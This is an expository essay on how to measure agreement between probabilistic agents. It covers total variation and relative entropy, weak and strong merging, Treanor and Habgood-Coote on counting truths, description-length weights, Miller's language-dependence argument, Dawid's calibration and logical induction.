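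Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures*, list several inequalities between the two measures, including Pinsker's inequality, TV² ≤ D/2. For one toss, it limits the largest gap to about 0.01, which is the gap's actual size. From 10,000 tosses on, the limit is above 1, which rules nothing out because the gap can never exceed 1.

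Over infinitely many tosses, neither measure distinguishes nearly identical coins from very different ones. QuantEcon describes two agents, one certain that a coin's bias is 0.30 and the other certain that it is 0.75. Their probabilities differ by 0.45 on each toss, but their distance is 1 and their total relative entropy is infinite, just as for nearly identical coins.

A third agent, R, initially thinks that all biases are equally likely, and then watches tosses of a coin whose bias is 0.51. R's credence in heads on the next toss approaches 0.51. But R always gives probability 0 to the bias being exactly 0.51, whereas Q gives it probability 1. QuantEcon notes that the distance between such a learner and the truth stays at 1 forever. By this measure, R is no closer to Q than P is, although P never learns anything.

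We can separate R from P by how fast the relative entropy grows. Over the first million tosses, it is about 6 nats between Q and R and about 200 nats between Q and P. But to use this, we have to either stop at some number of tosses or divide by the number of tosses and see what the average approaches. We are then averaging along a list again, and most questions have no natural order.

### Averaging over every event

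The largest gap can be misleading even when there are only finitely many questions. Suppose two historians agree about everything except whether a letter is a forgery, which one is certain of and the other is certain is false. Their distance is 1, the same as for two people who disagree about nearly everything.

We might try to fix this by looking at all the events instead of only the worst one. If there are finitely many possible worlds, there are finitely many events, so we can weight them equally, which is impossible for an infinite set of questions.

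Suppose there are N worlds, and therefore 2ᴺ events. Let p_w and q_w be the two agents' credences that w is the actual world. The gap on an event A is the sum of the differences p_w − q_w over the worlds in A. Since the differences over all N worlds add up to 0, we can also write this gap as

½ Σ s_w (p_w − q_w)

where s_w is 1 if w is in A and −1 if it isn't. Now square this and average over all events. For any two different worlds w and v, the product s_w s_v is 1 for half the events and −1 for the other half, so the terms that involve both worlds cancel. Only the squares remain:

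mean squared difference = ¼ Σ (p_w − q_w)²

Suppose P spreads its credence evenly over half of the N worlds and Q does the same over the other half. Their credences in each world then differ by 2/N. The squared differences add up to N × 4/N² = 4/N, and the mean squared difference over all propositions is a quarter of that, 1/N. But the largest gap is 1, because P assigns probability 1 to the proposition that the actual world is in the first half, and Q assigns it 0.

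With a million worlds, the mean squared difference is 0.000001, so the typical gap is about 0.001. Fewer than one event in 10²¹ has a gap above 0.01. A random event contains about half the worlds P considers possible and about half of those Q considers possible, so both agents have credence of about 0.5 in it. Almost all events are arbitrary collections of worlds like this that no one would ever ask about. If we count them all equally, two agents who have no possible world in common appear to agree almost perfectly.

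The average also depends on how finely we divide the worlds. Suppose someone is about to toss ten coins that both agents think are fair and unrelated to anything else. If we include the results in our description, each world splits into 1,024 worlds, and each agent divides its credence equally among them. The mean squared difference falls by a factor of 1,024, although neither agent has changed its mind. The largest gap stays the same, which is another reason to use it.

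For the coins with biases of 0.50 and 0.51, the mean squared difference between P and Q over all events falls as the number of tosses grows, while the largest gap rises. With one toss, there are four events (heads, tails, either and neither), the mean squared difference is 0.00005 and the largest gap is 0.01. With 100 tosses, the mean squared difference is about 8 × 10⁻³³ and the largest gap is 0.08. In the limit, the mean squared difference indicates perfect agreement and the largest gap indicates complete disagreement.

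### Asking only about the near future

The largest gap might work better if we left out events in the distant future. Kalai and Lehrer (1992) proposed something like this in *Weak and strong merging of opinions*, while studying how players in infinitely long games might reach an equilibrium. Two agents' opinions merge weakly if, for every fixed k, the largest gap on events settled by the next k observations approaches 0. Strong merging, which is merging in the Blackwell–Dubins sense, covers the whole infinite future.

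Noguchi (2015), in *Merging with a set of probability measures*, explains that game theorists prefer weak merging because players who value later payoffs less than earlier ones have no use for information about the infinite future. Noguchi also cites a result that weak merging holds exactly when the forecasts of the next observation converge, which makes it easier to check.

Weak merging gives a sensible result for the learner R. R merges weakly with Q because its credences about the next toss, or the next thousand tosses, approach Q's. P doesn't, because its credence about the next toss always differs from Q's by 0.01.

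Two agents can also merge weakly without merging strongly when neither is learning anything. In a QuantEcon exercise, both expect a series of independent, normally distributed measurements with variance 1. One thinks every measurement has mean 0, and the other thinks the mth has mean 2/√m. Their forecasts for any fixed number of future measurements converge, because 2/√m approaches 0. But it approaches 0 so slowly that their small differences keep adding up, and the distance between their forecasts over the whole future remains 1.

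Lehrer and Smorodinsky's *Compatible Measures and Merging* weakens the requirement further with "almost weak merging", which allows forecasts to differ substantially at rare times. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), almost weak merging holds whenever the total relative entropy of the one-step forecasts grows more slowly than the number of observations. The total between Q and R grows that slowly, but the total between Q and P increases by the same 0.0002 nats with every toss.

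These definitions work by restricting the questions. The restriction is well justified for a player who discounts the future. If each toss matters 1% less to her than the one before, the first 500 tosses have more than 99% of the total weight, and the long-run share of heads is irrelevant. But this is a weighting over dates, and it comes from what she cares about. A regulator who wants to know whether a slot machine pays out at the legal rate cares a great deal about the long-run rate and hardly at all about the next spin.

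Huttegger and his co-authors make the choice explicit by including a separate parameter in their definition of merging, the merging horizon, which specifies the events on which the agents have to agree. The horizon can range from the next observation alone to the whole future. Enlarging the set of events can never reduce the total variation distance or the relative entropy.

For our two coins, the largest gap is 0.01 with a horizon of one toss, 0.08 with a horizon of 100 and 0.68 with a horizon of 10,000. If we exclude only the events that take infinitely many tosses to settle, the gaps still come as close to 1 as we like. So we have to pick a maximum number of tosses, and nothing about the coins makes one number better than another.

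The same problem arises for a short list of questions. In the four-city example from the start, agent B had credence 0.7 in rain in Paris, Lima and Oslo, and the reference agent had credence 0.9. If only questions about single cities count, their largest gap is 0.2. If combinations also count, and both agents treat the cities as independent, the largest gap is about 0.39, on whether it will rain in all three. So we can do without weights only after deciding which events to include. Leaving out an event removes its influence entirely, even if it would have determined the whole score.

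### Coherent agents with the same possibilities

All of this assumes that both agents are coherent. If either is incoherent, we can still look for the largest gap between them, but we can't rely on their credences in individual worlds to find it. Suppose two agents both give each of four election candidates a 1/4 probability of winning, and two of the candidates belong to the same party. One agent has credence 0.5 that this party will win, as coherence requires, and the other has credence 0.9. They agree about every candidate, so the calculation we used for the polling experts gives a distance of 0, although they differ by 0.4 about the party.

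The measures also assume that both agents divide up the possibilities in the same way, which is easy to arrange in a simulation. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Farr, Cruickshank and colleagues (2026) had four software agents search a grid of 2,500 cells for a hidden target. Each agent's beliefs consisted of a probability for every cell, so it was always clear which numbers to compare.

Two doctors may not share a list like this. Suppose one gives three diagnoses probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, while the other gives them 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 and gives the remaining 0.2 to a disease the first doctor has never heard of. If we treat the first doctor's probability for that disease as 0, the total variation distance is 0.2, and the relative entropy is infinite when the average is taken using the second doctor's probabilities. If we instead leave the disease out and scale up the second doctor's other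 probabilities to add up to 1, the two doctors agree exactly and both measures are 0.

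## What counts as one question, and do trivial ones count?

Whoever chooses the questions for a comparison can leave some out, and can also give one opinion as much influence as they like by asking about it in many ways.

Suppose two neighbours are both certain that a dog is in the garden, but one is certain that it bit the postman and the other is certain that it bit no one. They agree on one of these two questions, so their measured agreement is 50%. If we add 98 questions asking whether the dog is in the house, in the basement, in Siberia and so on, the neighbours agree on all of them, and measured agreement rises to 99%. Suppose we instead add 98 questions asking whether the dog bit someone over 80 centimetres tall, over 81 centimetres, and so on up to 177. If both know that the postman is 180 centimetres tall, they disagree on all of these, and measured agreement falls to 1%.

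Suppose two agents are both certain of Q. They then agree completely on "Q or R", whatever R is, so one shared belief yields endless agreements. If they also differ by some amount on P, they differ by exactly the same amount on "P and Q". Replacing Q with other claims they are both certain of yields endless disagreements from that one dispute.

If we drop every question whose answer follows from the answers to others, we still have to choose which questions to keep. Suppose both neighbours know that the dog is in the garden, the house or the shed. Then "in the garden" implies "not in the house" and "not in the shed", and those two imply "in the garden", so we could keep either the first question or the other two. The dropped questions can also carry information when people are less than certain. Two people with credence 0.9 that the dog is in the garden may still disagree about where it is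 if it isn't there.

### Treanor's case against counting

Treanor faces the same difficulty in asking what it is for one person to know more than another. Treanor takes the dog example from the philosopher Michael Williams, who asked whether someone who believes his dog is in the garden also believes that it is not in Siberia, or whether the first belief already includes the second.

Treanor's first objection to counting is that it can't measure ignorance. Almost everyone accepts that there are infinitely many truths. If so, an adult who knows finitely many of them is ignorant of exactly as many as at the age of ten, although adults are obviously less ignorant than they were as children. The objection applies even if, as some philosophers think, people have only finitely many beliefs, so that we could count what each person knows. We can't always avoid the problem by checking whether one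 body of knowledge contains the other, because most adults have forgotten some things they knew at ten.

Treanor also doubts that beliefs come in units. We can count the letters in a printed word, but, in Peter Geach's example, we can't count the seas, because the word "sea" doesn't divide the world's water into separate items. Belief may be more like water, since no one could believe that there is milk in the refrigerator without also having some beliefs about milk, refrigerators and how one object can contain another. On this view, what we call one belief is a sentence-sized portion of a continuous body of belief, and the number of portions is a poor measure of how much someone believes.

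The philosopher David Lewis compared belief to a map. Any piece of a map of Melbourne that shows that the suburb of Collingwood is east of Fitzroy will also show that the two suburbs are adjacent, and something of their shapes. Lewis concluded that "beliefs" is "a bogus plural". Robert Stalnaker objected that Lewis had confused the map with what it represents. Even if there is a single map in someone's head, it determines many propositions, and the word "beliefs" refers to those. Treanor thinks Stalnaker is right about this, but that propositions are no easier to count, because it is just as hard to say what would make something exactly one proposition.

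This part of the argument is the least conclusive, as Treanor more or less admits. It matters even for a written test, because the number of sentences in the test, though definite, is arbitrary. In *Truth and Epistemic Value*, Treanor compares the *Encyclopedia Britannica* with a 37-sentence tourist pamphlet about a ruined Scottish castle, and supposes that both are entirely true. If a publisher printed the whole encyclopedia as one sentence, a count of true sentences would favor the pamphlet by 37 to 1.

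Perhaps we could rewrite both texts in a special vocabulary in which each sentence states exactly one simple fact. "Francis is a bachelor" would become at least three sentences, saying that he is adult, male and unmarried. Bertrand Russell and the young Ludwig Wittgenstein hoped for something like this. Treanor thinks it very speculative that such simple facts exist, and the rewriting would also change what the texts say. For example, the pamphlet says that the castle is made of sandstone, but a full analysis would have to spell out what sandstone is, which the pamphlet doesn't do.

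### Smith, Jones and truths of different sizes

Treanor argues that even if there were simple facts to count, they might differ in size. In his main example, Smith travels the world and learns everything in a 30-volume encyclopedia. Jones spends his life in a windowless room with nothing but a tape measure, which he repeatedly pulls out to memorize the reading. While Smith learns how plants use sunlight, Jones learns that the tape read about 43 inches on pull number 25,234,344. Treanor stipulates that Jones works fast enough to learn at least as many simple truths as Smith, and that both totals are finite. He still thinks Smith clearly knows more.

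A later example, from Treanor's *Perspectivalism about knowledge and error* (2019), compares two people who know equally many truths about Edinburgh. Charlie knows that it is the capital of Scotland, that about 500,000 people live there and that it grew up around a castle. Zachary knows that Socrates never visited it, that it wouldn't fit on the head of a pin, that it is not the number 5 and that it is not the number 6. For all Zachary knows, Edinburgh could be the Andromeda galaxy. We can see what he lacks without knowing anyone's interests, which makes it harder to say that such comparisons are about which truths are interesting rather than how much each person knows.

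A similar dispute exists in the theory of inquiry. Many philosophers have argued that inquiry can't simply aim at truth, because we would rather learn that stars form when clouds of hydrogen collapse than learn the distance between two grains of sand. In *Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry*, Treanor questions whether the sentence about stars and the sentence about sand contain the same amount of truth. Hu (2016), in *Why Do True Beliefs Differ in Epistemic Value?*, reports the core of Treanor's argument, which is that the sentence about sand might contain one truth, or three if we spell out that each thing is a grain of sand, or five if we add that each exists.

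Hu replies that how many truths a person believes is a matter of psychology, since someone can believe a sentence without believing everything it implies. Hu also offers a case where the exact count doesn't matter. One set contains beliefs about the number of commas on every page of every book published since 1990, and the other contains only the belief that combustion requires oxygen. However we divide up the belief about oxygen, there are surely more beliefs about commas, yet the belief about oxygen seems worth more.

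This is a fair objection to the claim that no one can ever tell which of two sets has more members. It doesn't count against the idea that truths differ in size, since Treanor can say about the commas what he says about Jones. Hu's appeal to psychology also doesn't help much with measuring agreement. It excludes implications the agents have never considered, but any agent who answers our question about Siberia has considered it by then.

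### Similarity instead of number

Treanor first considers measuring someone's knowledge by how far the actual world is from the most remote possible world compatible with what they know. On this measure, learning that electrons exist would add more knowledge than learning that a shirt has an even number of threads, because it would rule out some very remote worlds. But truths of mathematics hold in every possible world, so learning them would add nothing to anyone's knowledge. Working out the consequences of what one already knows would also add nothing.

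He therefore proposes that a person knows more when their picture of the world is more similar to the world. Pictures that leave things out can still be better or worse likenesses, as portraits can. Smith's picture is much more like the world than Jones's, although neither contains any errors. We could measure agreement in the same way, by how similar two agents' pictures are to each other. Padding the list with questions about Siberia wouldn't affect the result, because it wouldn't change either picture.

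The proposal works only if similarity isn't itself a matter of counting. Treanor relies here on Lewis's account of abundant properties, on which there is a property for every condition anyone could state, however arbitrary, such as being either an apple or more than a mile from Peru. Any two things, whether two apples or an apple and Mount Everest, share infinitely many of these properties and differ in infinitely many others.

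The physicist Satosi Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem shows that the problem arises even in finite cases. Two swans and a duckling can form eight sets, including the empty one. Suppose that belonging to each set counts as a property. The two swans are both in two of the sets (the set of both swans and the set of all three birds) and both missing from two others. The remaining four sets contain only one of the swans. The counts are the same for either swan and the duckling.

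N things can form 2ᴺ sets, and belonging to a given set can be treated as a property. A set that contains two particular things can include or leave out each of the other N − 2, so any two things share 2ᴺ⁻² properties. If all properties count equally, a duckling is as similar to a swan as one swan is to another. Judging the swans more alike means giving some properties more weight than others.

If we replace the birds with possible worlds, the sets become propositions. Two agents who are certain of different worlds disagree on exactly half of all propositions, whether their worlds differ by one thread in a shirt or in almost every respect. This matches the average over all events in the previous section, which gives two such agents a mean squared difference of ¼(1 + 1) = ½. For infinitely many propositions, Treanor cites an argument by David Vander Laan. If two worlds differ on P, they also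 differ on "if Q, then P" for every Q that is true in both. Vander Laan concludes that any two worlds differ on as many propositions as there are propositions in total.

A measure of similarity has to favour some respects over others. Treanor accepts that "importance" has "to enter somewhere". He quotes Nelson Goodman, who thought that the importance of a property changes with every shift of context and interest. If Goodman is right, how much someone knows depends on who is asking. Treanor hopes to avoid this conclusion by appealing to what Lewis called natural properties, those that mark real resemblances. Electrons would be alike in being negatively charged even if there were no people to care, whereas things smaller than the moon would have little in common.

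If Treanor is right, no one has to choose the weights, because they depend on how natural the properties are. But it isn't clear that this gives the results he wants. Jones's truths are about length, which seems as natural as most of the properties in an encyclopedia. To explain why Jones knows so little, the measure also has to discount repetition, and we would need to know by how much.

Natural properties may also be the wrong ones for many comparisons. Sass notes in *Veritism, Naturalness, and Epistemic Significance* that Lewis and Theodore Sider roughly equate the most natural properties with the most fundamental. On that ranking, two doctors' views about electrons would count for more than their views about measles. Sass asks why some true beliefs are worth more than others, such as why it seems better to believe that an emerald is green than that it is green or a penguin. Sider's explanation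 is that being green is more natural, while Sass argues that significance explains it better. If Sass is right, we would again have to decide how significant each question is.

Treanor leaves open whether similarity reduces to anything else, so one could treat overall similarity as basic rather than as a weighted sum of similarities in particular respects. This might be enough for Smith and Jones, where the answer seems obvious, but it doesn't help when one doctor shares a colleague's views about heart disease and another shares her views about infections. To say which doctor thinks more like her, we have to decide how much each subject matters. The similarity measure removes the need to count sentences, but choosing the respects still involves weighting.

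### Counting answers to a chosen question

Habgood-Coote (2022), in *Knowing more (about questions)*, defends counting by changing what we count. He thinks there is something odd about saying that Dorcas knows more than Xenia. The natural response is "about what?" So we should first fix a question and then see how many of its complete answers each person can rule out. A complete answer settles everything that the question asks, and only one can be true. (Questions here need not be yes-or-no questions.)

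For example, if Ann and Bob were the only people invited to a party, "Who came?" has four complete answers: neither, only Ann, only Bob, and both. Someone who knows that Bob came if Ann did can rule out one answer. Someone who knows that Ann came can rule out two. Someone who knows that both came can rule out three, and so knows the most about who came.

This approach handles the dog example well. Suppose the complete answers to "Where is the dog?" are the garden, the house, the shed and somewhere else. Someone who knows the dog is in the garden has ruled out the other three answers and has nothing left to learn. Knowing that it isn't in Siberia adds nothing, because Siberia is only part of "somewhere else".

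The method depends on having one question and one list of answers. According to Habgood-Coote, the conversation supplies them. If someone asks how best to train for a marathon and is told that Lizzie knows much more than Rich, the comparison is about marathon training. Context also settles:

- which people "who" covers, such as the speaker's friends;
- whether someone "came" if they stayed for only five minutes;
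- how one has to identify a person, for example by name or by picking them out of a line-up;
- how finely to divide the answers, since most discussions of the 1990s don't require us to know what the British prime minister had for breakfast on a particular day.

Sometimes context replaces the question with a different one. "Is the standard model of physics correct?" has only two complete answers, so we can't use it to rank two people who are both unsure. Someone who says that one of them knows more about it probably means that she knows more about the evidence. If the context supplies no question, the comparison is incomplete. Habgood-Coote doesn't think this is a great loss, since we often want to know who knows more about plumbing but rarely who knows more about everything.

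He might say that Smith knows more than Jones about the topics in the encyclopedia and Jones knows more about the tape measure. A context can also supply a very general question, about which Smith would presumably know more. But then how much the tape measure counts depends on which general question is chosen and how finely its answers are divided.

Habgood-Coote himself raises several difficulties with counting answers. Suppose one person knows that the number of planets is 7, 8 or 9, and another knows that it is 9, 100 or 972. Both have three answers left, yet the first seems to know more. He suggests that we may be comparing them on a narrower question, such as whether there are fewer than 100 planets. The count also depends on how evenly we divide the possibilities. If we divide the garden into ten spots and treat the house as one, someone who knows that the dog isn't in the garden rules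 out ten answers, while someone who knows that it isn't in the house rules out only one.

Comparisons between different questions are harder still. If a question has four complete answers and someone has ruled out three, she knows all there is to know about it. But if she has ruled out 16 of the 64 answers to another question, then by a simple count she knows more about the second. We could use proportions instead, which gives 75% for the first and 25% for the second, or combine the two questions into one. Habgood-Coote treats any such choice as a makeshift solution, and he needs another for questions with infinitely many answers. If two people each know whether there is an electron at one particular point in space and time, both have ruled out infinitely many complete answers about where all the electrons are. He proposes counting the points where each person knows whether there is an electron,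 which works until both know infinitely many.

His account concerns knowledge, and he leaves credences for later work. But complete answers form a partition, so we can compare two agents' credences in them without weights by taking half the sum of the absolute differences, as with the election candidates. Suppose one neighbour has credence 0.9 that the dog is in the garden and 0.1 that it is in the house, and the other has 0.6 and 0.4. They differ by 0.3 about where the dog is. Adding 98 places that both consider impossible doesn't change this figure. If we instead treated the 100 places as separate yes-or-no questions and averaged the differences, the disagreement would be 0.006.

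This removes the effect of padding within a question, but we still have to decide where one question ends and the next begins, and that decision can change which agent is closer. Suppose a reference agent has credence 0.9 in rain tomorrow in each of ten cities. Agent A has the same credence for nine of the cities but 0.1 for the tenth. Agent B has credence 0.7 for all ten. If we treat the cities as ten questions and average the gaps, A's score is 0.08 and B's is 0.20, so A is closer. But "In which of the ten cities will it rain?" is also a single question, with 1,024 complete answers. If all three agents treat the cities as independent, A's distance from the reference agent on this question is 0.80 and B's is about 0.59, so B is closer.

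## Can simpler questions be given more weight without favouring one language?

A weighting over infinitely many questions has to favour some of them, and simplicity is perhaps the least arbitrary basis for choosing which. The usual method is to write every question as a string of 0s and 1s and give longer strings less weight.

### Weights from description length

We first give each question a codeword from a code in which no codeword is the beginning of another, such as 0, 10, 110 and 111. A question whose codeword has L bits then gets weight 2^(−L). In this example the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to 1.

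Weights of this kind never add up to more than 1, even for infinitely many questions. If we toss a fair coin forever and write down 0 for tails and 1 for heads, the probability that the results start with a particular L-bit codeword is 2^(−L). The results can't start with two different codewords, because no codeword is the beginning of another. So the probabilities, which are also the weights, add up to at most 1. If the total is less than 1, we can divide every weight by it so that they add up to 1.

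This makes a question's weight depend on how much it takes to state it, instead of on an arbitrary list. It also limits the effect of padding. Before we divide by the total, all the codewords that start with the same k bits have a combined weight of at most 2^(−k). If every question about where the dog is starts with the same 30 bits, their combined weight can't exceed about one in a billion, even if we ask about Siberia and a million other places.

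But the weights depend heavily on the code. Ordinary English can serve as the code if each character takes 8 bits and a question mark appears only at the end. "Will it rain in Lima?" has 21 characters and "Will it rain in Paris?" has 22, so the Lima question gets 256 times as much weight. If these are the only questions, two agents who agree about Paris and disagree completely about Lima have a disagreement score of 0.996. In Italian, where Paris is Parigi, the Lima question gets 65,536 times as much weight. With the airport codes LIM and CDG, the questions count equally and the score is 0.5.

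To avoid relying on how a question is spelled, we can measure its complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that prints it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. No algorithm can find the shortest program for every question, so in practice we would have to approximate it. The length also depends on the programming language, but a theorem limits how much it can vary.

### The invariance theorem

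Let U and V be two universal programming languages, meaning that each can run programs written in any other language once we supply an interpreter. Suppose an interpreter for V, written in U, takes c bits. If we put it in front of a V program, we get a U program that prints the same thing. So for every question q, the shortest descriptions satisfy

K_U(q) ≤ K_V(q) + c

The same holds in the other direction with an interpreter for U written in V. If c is the length of the longer interpreter, switching languages changes each description length by at most c bits and each weight by a factor of at most 2^c. Dividing the weights by their total can add another factor of up to 2^c. *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited* (Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen, 2015) credits Solomonoff and Kolmogorov with the idea behind this. It calls a language optimal if its shortest descriptions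 are never more than a constant number of bits longer than those in any other language.

The constant c matters here because most of the weight is on short descriptions. Theorists can often ignore it when descriptions are very long, because it is tiny in comparison. If c is 20, then 2^c is 1,048,576, so a question with a tenth of the weight in one language could have about a ten-millionth in another. Twenty bits is optimistic, since it is less than three characters of text and an interpreter for a real programming language would probably take thousands of bits.

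The theorem does guarantee that some comparisons hold in both languages. If switching languages changes no weight by more than a factor of 2^c, it changes no agent's weighted distance from a reference agent by more than that factor. So if B's distance is more than 2^(2c) times A's in one language, A is also closer in the other. For c = 1 the required factor is 4, but for c = 20 it is about a trillion.

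We can also design a language to favour any question we like. For example, we can take any code, put a 1 in front of every codeword, and give the codeword 0 to "Did the dog bite the postman?" No codeword is the beginning of another, the dog question has weight 1/2, and every other question's codeword is only one bit longer. If we put seven 1s in front instead, the dog question has more than 98% of the total weight, so two neighbours who agree about everything except the bite are measured as disagreeing almost completely.

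One could object that this language is rigged. But to say so, we need some standard by which other languages are not.

### Miller's weather

The philosopher David Miller showed in the 1970s how hard it is to avoid favouring one language, while criticizing attempts to say which of two false theories is closer to the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) presents his argument with three theories about the weather on a day that is in fact hot, rainy and windy. We can describe that day with the words "hot", "rainy" and "windy", or with "hot" and two new words. Weather is "Minnesotan" if it is both hot and rainy or neither, and "Arizonan" if it is both hot and windy or neither.

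| | In the first vocabulary | Errors | In the second vocabulary | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | hot, rainy, windy | 0 | hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 0 |
| A | cold, rainy, windy | 1 | cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
| B | cold, dry, windy | 2 | cold, Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 2 |
| C | cold, dry, still | 3 | cold, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |

A is the best theory in the first vocabulary and the worst in the second. We can't dismiss the second just because its words have contrived definitions, since the two vocabularies are logically symmetrical. Someone who grew up with the second could make the same complaint about ours, because weather is rainy exactly when it is either hot and Minnesotan or neither.

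The argument also applies to agreement if we replace the truth with a reference agent who is certain that it is hot, rainy and windy, and each of the three theories with an agent who is certain of it. Suppose we ask about all five conditions. Speakers of each language give two-bit codewords to its three basic words and three-bit codewords to the two words they have to define, so the weights are 1/4 and 1/8. In the first language, A's disagreement score is 0.5 and C's is 0.75. In the second, the two scores are swapped, although no codeword's length changes by more than one bit and the agents' beliefs stay the same.

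For quantities, a forecast can be closer on every question and still lose that advantage when we replace the questions with equivalent ones. Suppose two objects are both moving at 10 metres per second. The first forecast of their speeds is 11 and 11, and the second is 12 and 8, so the first is closer on both. We could instead ask for the sum of the speeds and for twice the first speed plus the second, which together contain the same information. The true values are 20 and 30. The first forecast implies 22 and 33, and the second implies 20 and 32, so the second is closer on both.

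Fitelson (2012), in *Accuracy, Language Dependence and Joyce's Argument for Probabilism*, applies Miller's version of this argument to credences, treating them as estimates of a proposition's truth value (1 if true, 0 if false). Pedersen and Glymour reply in *What Language Dependence Problem?* that he has to transform credences nonlinearly, which they consider illegitimate. Even if they are right, the problem remains for the five weather questions, because there we changed only the weights, not the credences.

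### Are some vocabularies more natural?

Most people would answer Miller by saying that "rainy" names a real feature of the weather and "Minnesotan" doesn't. Treanor gave a similar answer about properties in general. The philosopher David Armstrong thought that we discover which features are real through developed science, so our best guess would be the features named by the basic terms of our best physics.

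We may not know which vocabulary is natural. Suppose all we learn is that it's raining. If "hot", "rainy" and "windy" are the right terms, A must be closer to the truth than B, because they differ only about rain. If the other terms are right, this no longer follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that we might find evidence about which features are real, perhaps from which of them enter into causal relations, and average over the candidate vocabularies, weighting each by its probability. We could do the same for agreement, but two people with different views about which vocabulary is natural would get different scores for the same pair of agents.

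Titelbaum (2010), in *Not Enough There There*, gives a reason to take natural vocabularies seriously. He argues that language dependence affects any account of how to draw conclusions from evidence, and that evidence alone is not enough to favour some conclusions over others. If so, anyone who learns from experience already has to treat some vocabularies as better than others, and it would not be strange to weight questions by the same preference. But a vocabulary that suits prediction may not suit a particular comparison. For example, the terms of physics would be the wrong ones for comparing two doctors' beliefs.

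Pavel Tichý, who worked on the same problem as Miller, gave a more radical answer: he denied that the two vocabularies express the same propositions. "Hot, rainy, windy" and "cold, rainy, windy" differ in one respect, whereas their supposed translations differ in three. If a possibility's identity depends partly on such relations, the translations fail and there is no reversal. But then two agents who thought in different vocabularies would have few opinions about the same propositions, so we could hardly measure their agreement.

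If two agents share a language, I think the practical approach is to fix the code before we see their answers, then check whether the result holds under a few other reasonable codes. This stops us from choosing a code to get the result we want, but it doesn't make the chosen code the correct one.

### Right on almost all questions

We could instead give all questions of the same size equal weight and see what happens as the size grows. This is like natural density, with the questions ordered by size. A result about computer programs shows how misleading this method can be.

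The halting problem is to say whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. No algorithm answers correctly for every program. But *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (Hamkins and Miasnikov, 2006) proves that, for one standard kind of machine, a simple algorithm answers correctly for almost all programs, in the sense that the share it gets right among programs with n internal states approaches 1 as n grows.

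The machine has a head that reads and writes 0s and 1s on a tape, which has a left end but goes on forever to the right. For each state and each symbol the head might read, the program specifies what to write, whether to move left or right, and which state to enter next, which can be a halting state. The algorithm runs the program until the program halts, the head falls off the left end, or a state repeats. In the first two cases the answer is clear, and in the third the algorithm gives no answer.

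When n is large, it rarely fails to give an answer. There are so many states that most programs enter a new one at each of their first k steps. From a new state, half of all programs move the head left and half move it right, so the head follows a random walk. A random walk that starts at the left end eventually falls off with probability 1. In half of all programs, the head falls off on the first move.

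Hamkins and Miasnikov count a program as not halting if the machine's head falls off the end of the tape, so hardly any programs halt. Someone who always answers "no", without looking at the program, is therefore also right almost every time. If falling off counted as halting, always answering "yes" would be right almost every time instead. By this measure, an expert on these machines agrees almost perfectly with someone who always says "no", although they disagree about every program that halts.

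The proof depends on the head being able to fall off the end of the tape, which can't happen if the tape is infinite in both directions. For machines with such a tape, Hamkins and Miasnikov could settle only about 13.5% of cases, the programs that contain no instruction to halt. Whether any algorithm could settle almost all cases was still unknown when Bienvenu and his co-authors wrote in 2015. Hamkins and Miasnikov call this sensitivity to the model unsatisfactory. They also point out that if code that doesn't compile counted as a C++ program, almost every C++ program would be trivial for that reason alone.

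The result reverses for optimal languages. Bienvenu and colleagues count all programs of up to n bits equally, and show that every algorithm fails on at least some fixed positive share of them once n is large enough. The share of programs that halt doesn't approach a limit as n grows. So whether the hard cases become negligible depends on the formalism, even among formalisms that can express every computation.

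### Testing many sequences instead of one weighting

We could require an agent to do well under a large class of weightings instead of choosing one. The statistician A. P. Dawid proved a theorem of this kind about a weather forecaster who gives a probability of rain each day and then learns whether it rained. A forecaster is calibrated if his probabilities match how often it rains, so that, for example, it rains on about 30% of the days for which he said 30%.

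*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) lets us test a weather forecaster on any selection of days, provided that we decide whether to include each day using only what the forecaster knew the day before. We could pick every Tuesday, every day after a rainy one, or every day with a forecast chance of rain near 30%. If the selection never ends, a coherent forecaster gives probability 1 that the gap between the average forecast on the selected days and the proportion of them on which it rains will approach 0.

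No one has to decide which days matter most, but the probability of 1 is the forecaster's own probability of being calibrated. Joseph Kadane, commenting on the paper, describes someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. This person is coherent, and so is someone who is sure of the opposite. Both are certain that they will be calibrated, yet their initial credences in rain differ by 1 for every day.

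Dawid thought the theorem was a problem for coherence, because it means a coherent forecaster cannot doubt his own calibration, whatever his record. He wondered whether some forecaster might be calibrated no matter what happened. Oakes (1985) showed that none could be, since the chance of rain could always depend on the forecast. For instance, it could be 90% whenever the forecast is below 50%, and 10% otherwise.

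If two forecasters actually are calibrated, their forecasts must agree in the limit, as Dawid (1985) proves in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*. To see roughly why, suppose that P's forecast exceeded Q's by more than 0.1 on infinitely many days. On those days, P's average forecast would always be more than 0.1 above Q's. But calibration would require both averages to approach the proportion of those days that were rainy, so they could not stay that far apart. The forecasts they agree on still depend on what information they use.

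This is agreement without a choice of weights, but only in the limit. As Kadane says, what happens over a finite number of days doesn't constrain a limit. P and Q could disagree completely for the first thousand years and still agree in the limit.

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022) apply a similar idea to finite data in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*. If two models' predictions of disease risk differ substantially for many patients, we can pick out a large group for whom one model's predictions are consistently higher. The proportion of this group who fall ill can't match both average predictions, so we correct a model that got it wrong, and repeat until substantial differences are rare. According to *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025), each correction can only improve accuracy. But the differences become rare only among patients in the population that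 supplied the data. That population provides the weighting, so the models may still disagree completely about an unusual kind of patient.

### Logical induction

Dawid's forecaster needs answers to arrive every day. In mathematics, many answers take far longer to work out than the questions take to write down. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language and revises these probabilities daily while a slower process proves theorems. The probabilities serve as market prices, so a sentence with probability 0.5 costs 50 cents and pays a dollar if it is true. Roughly, a sequence of such prices is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount.

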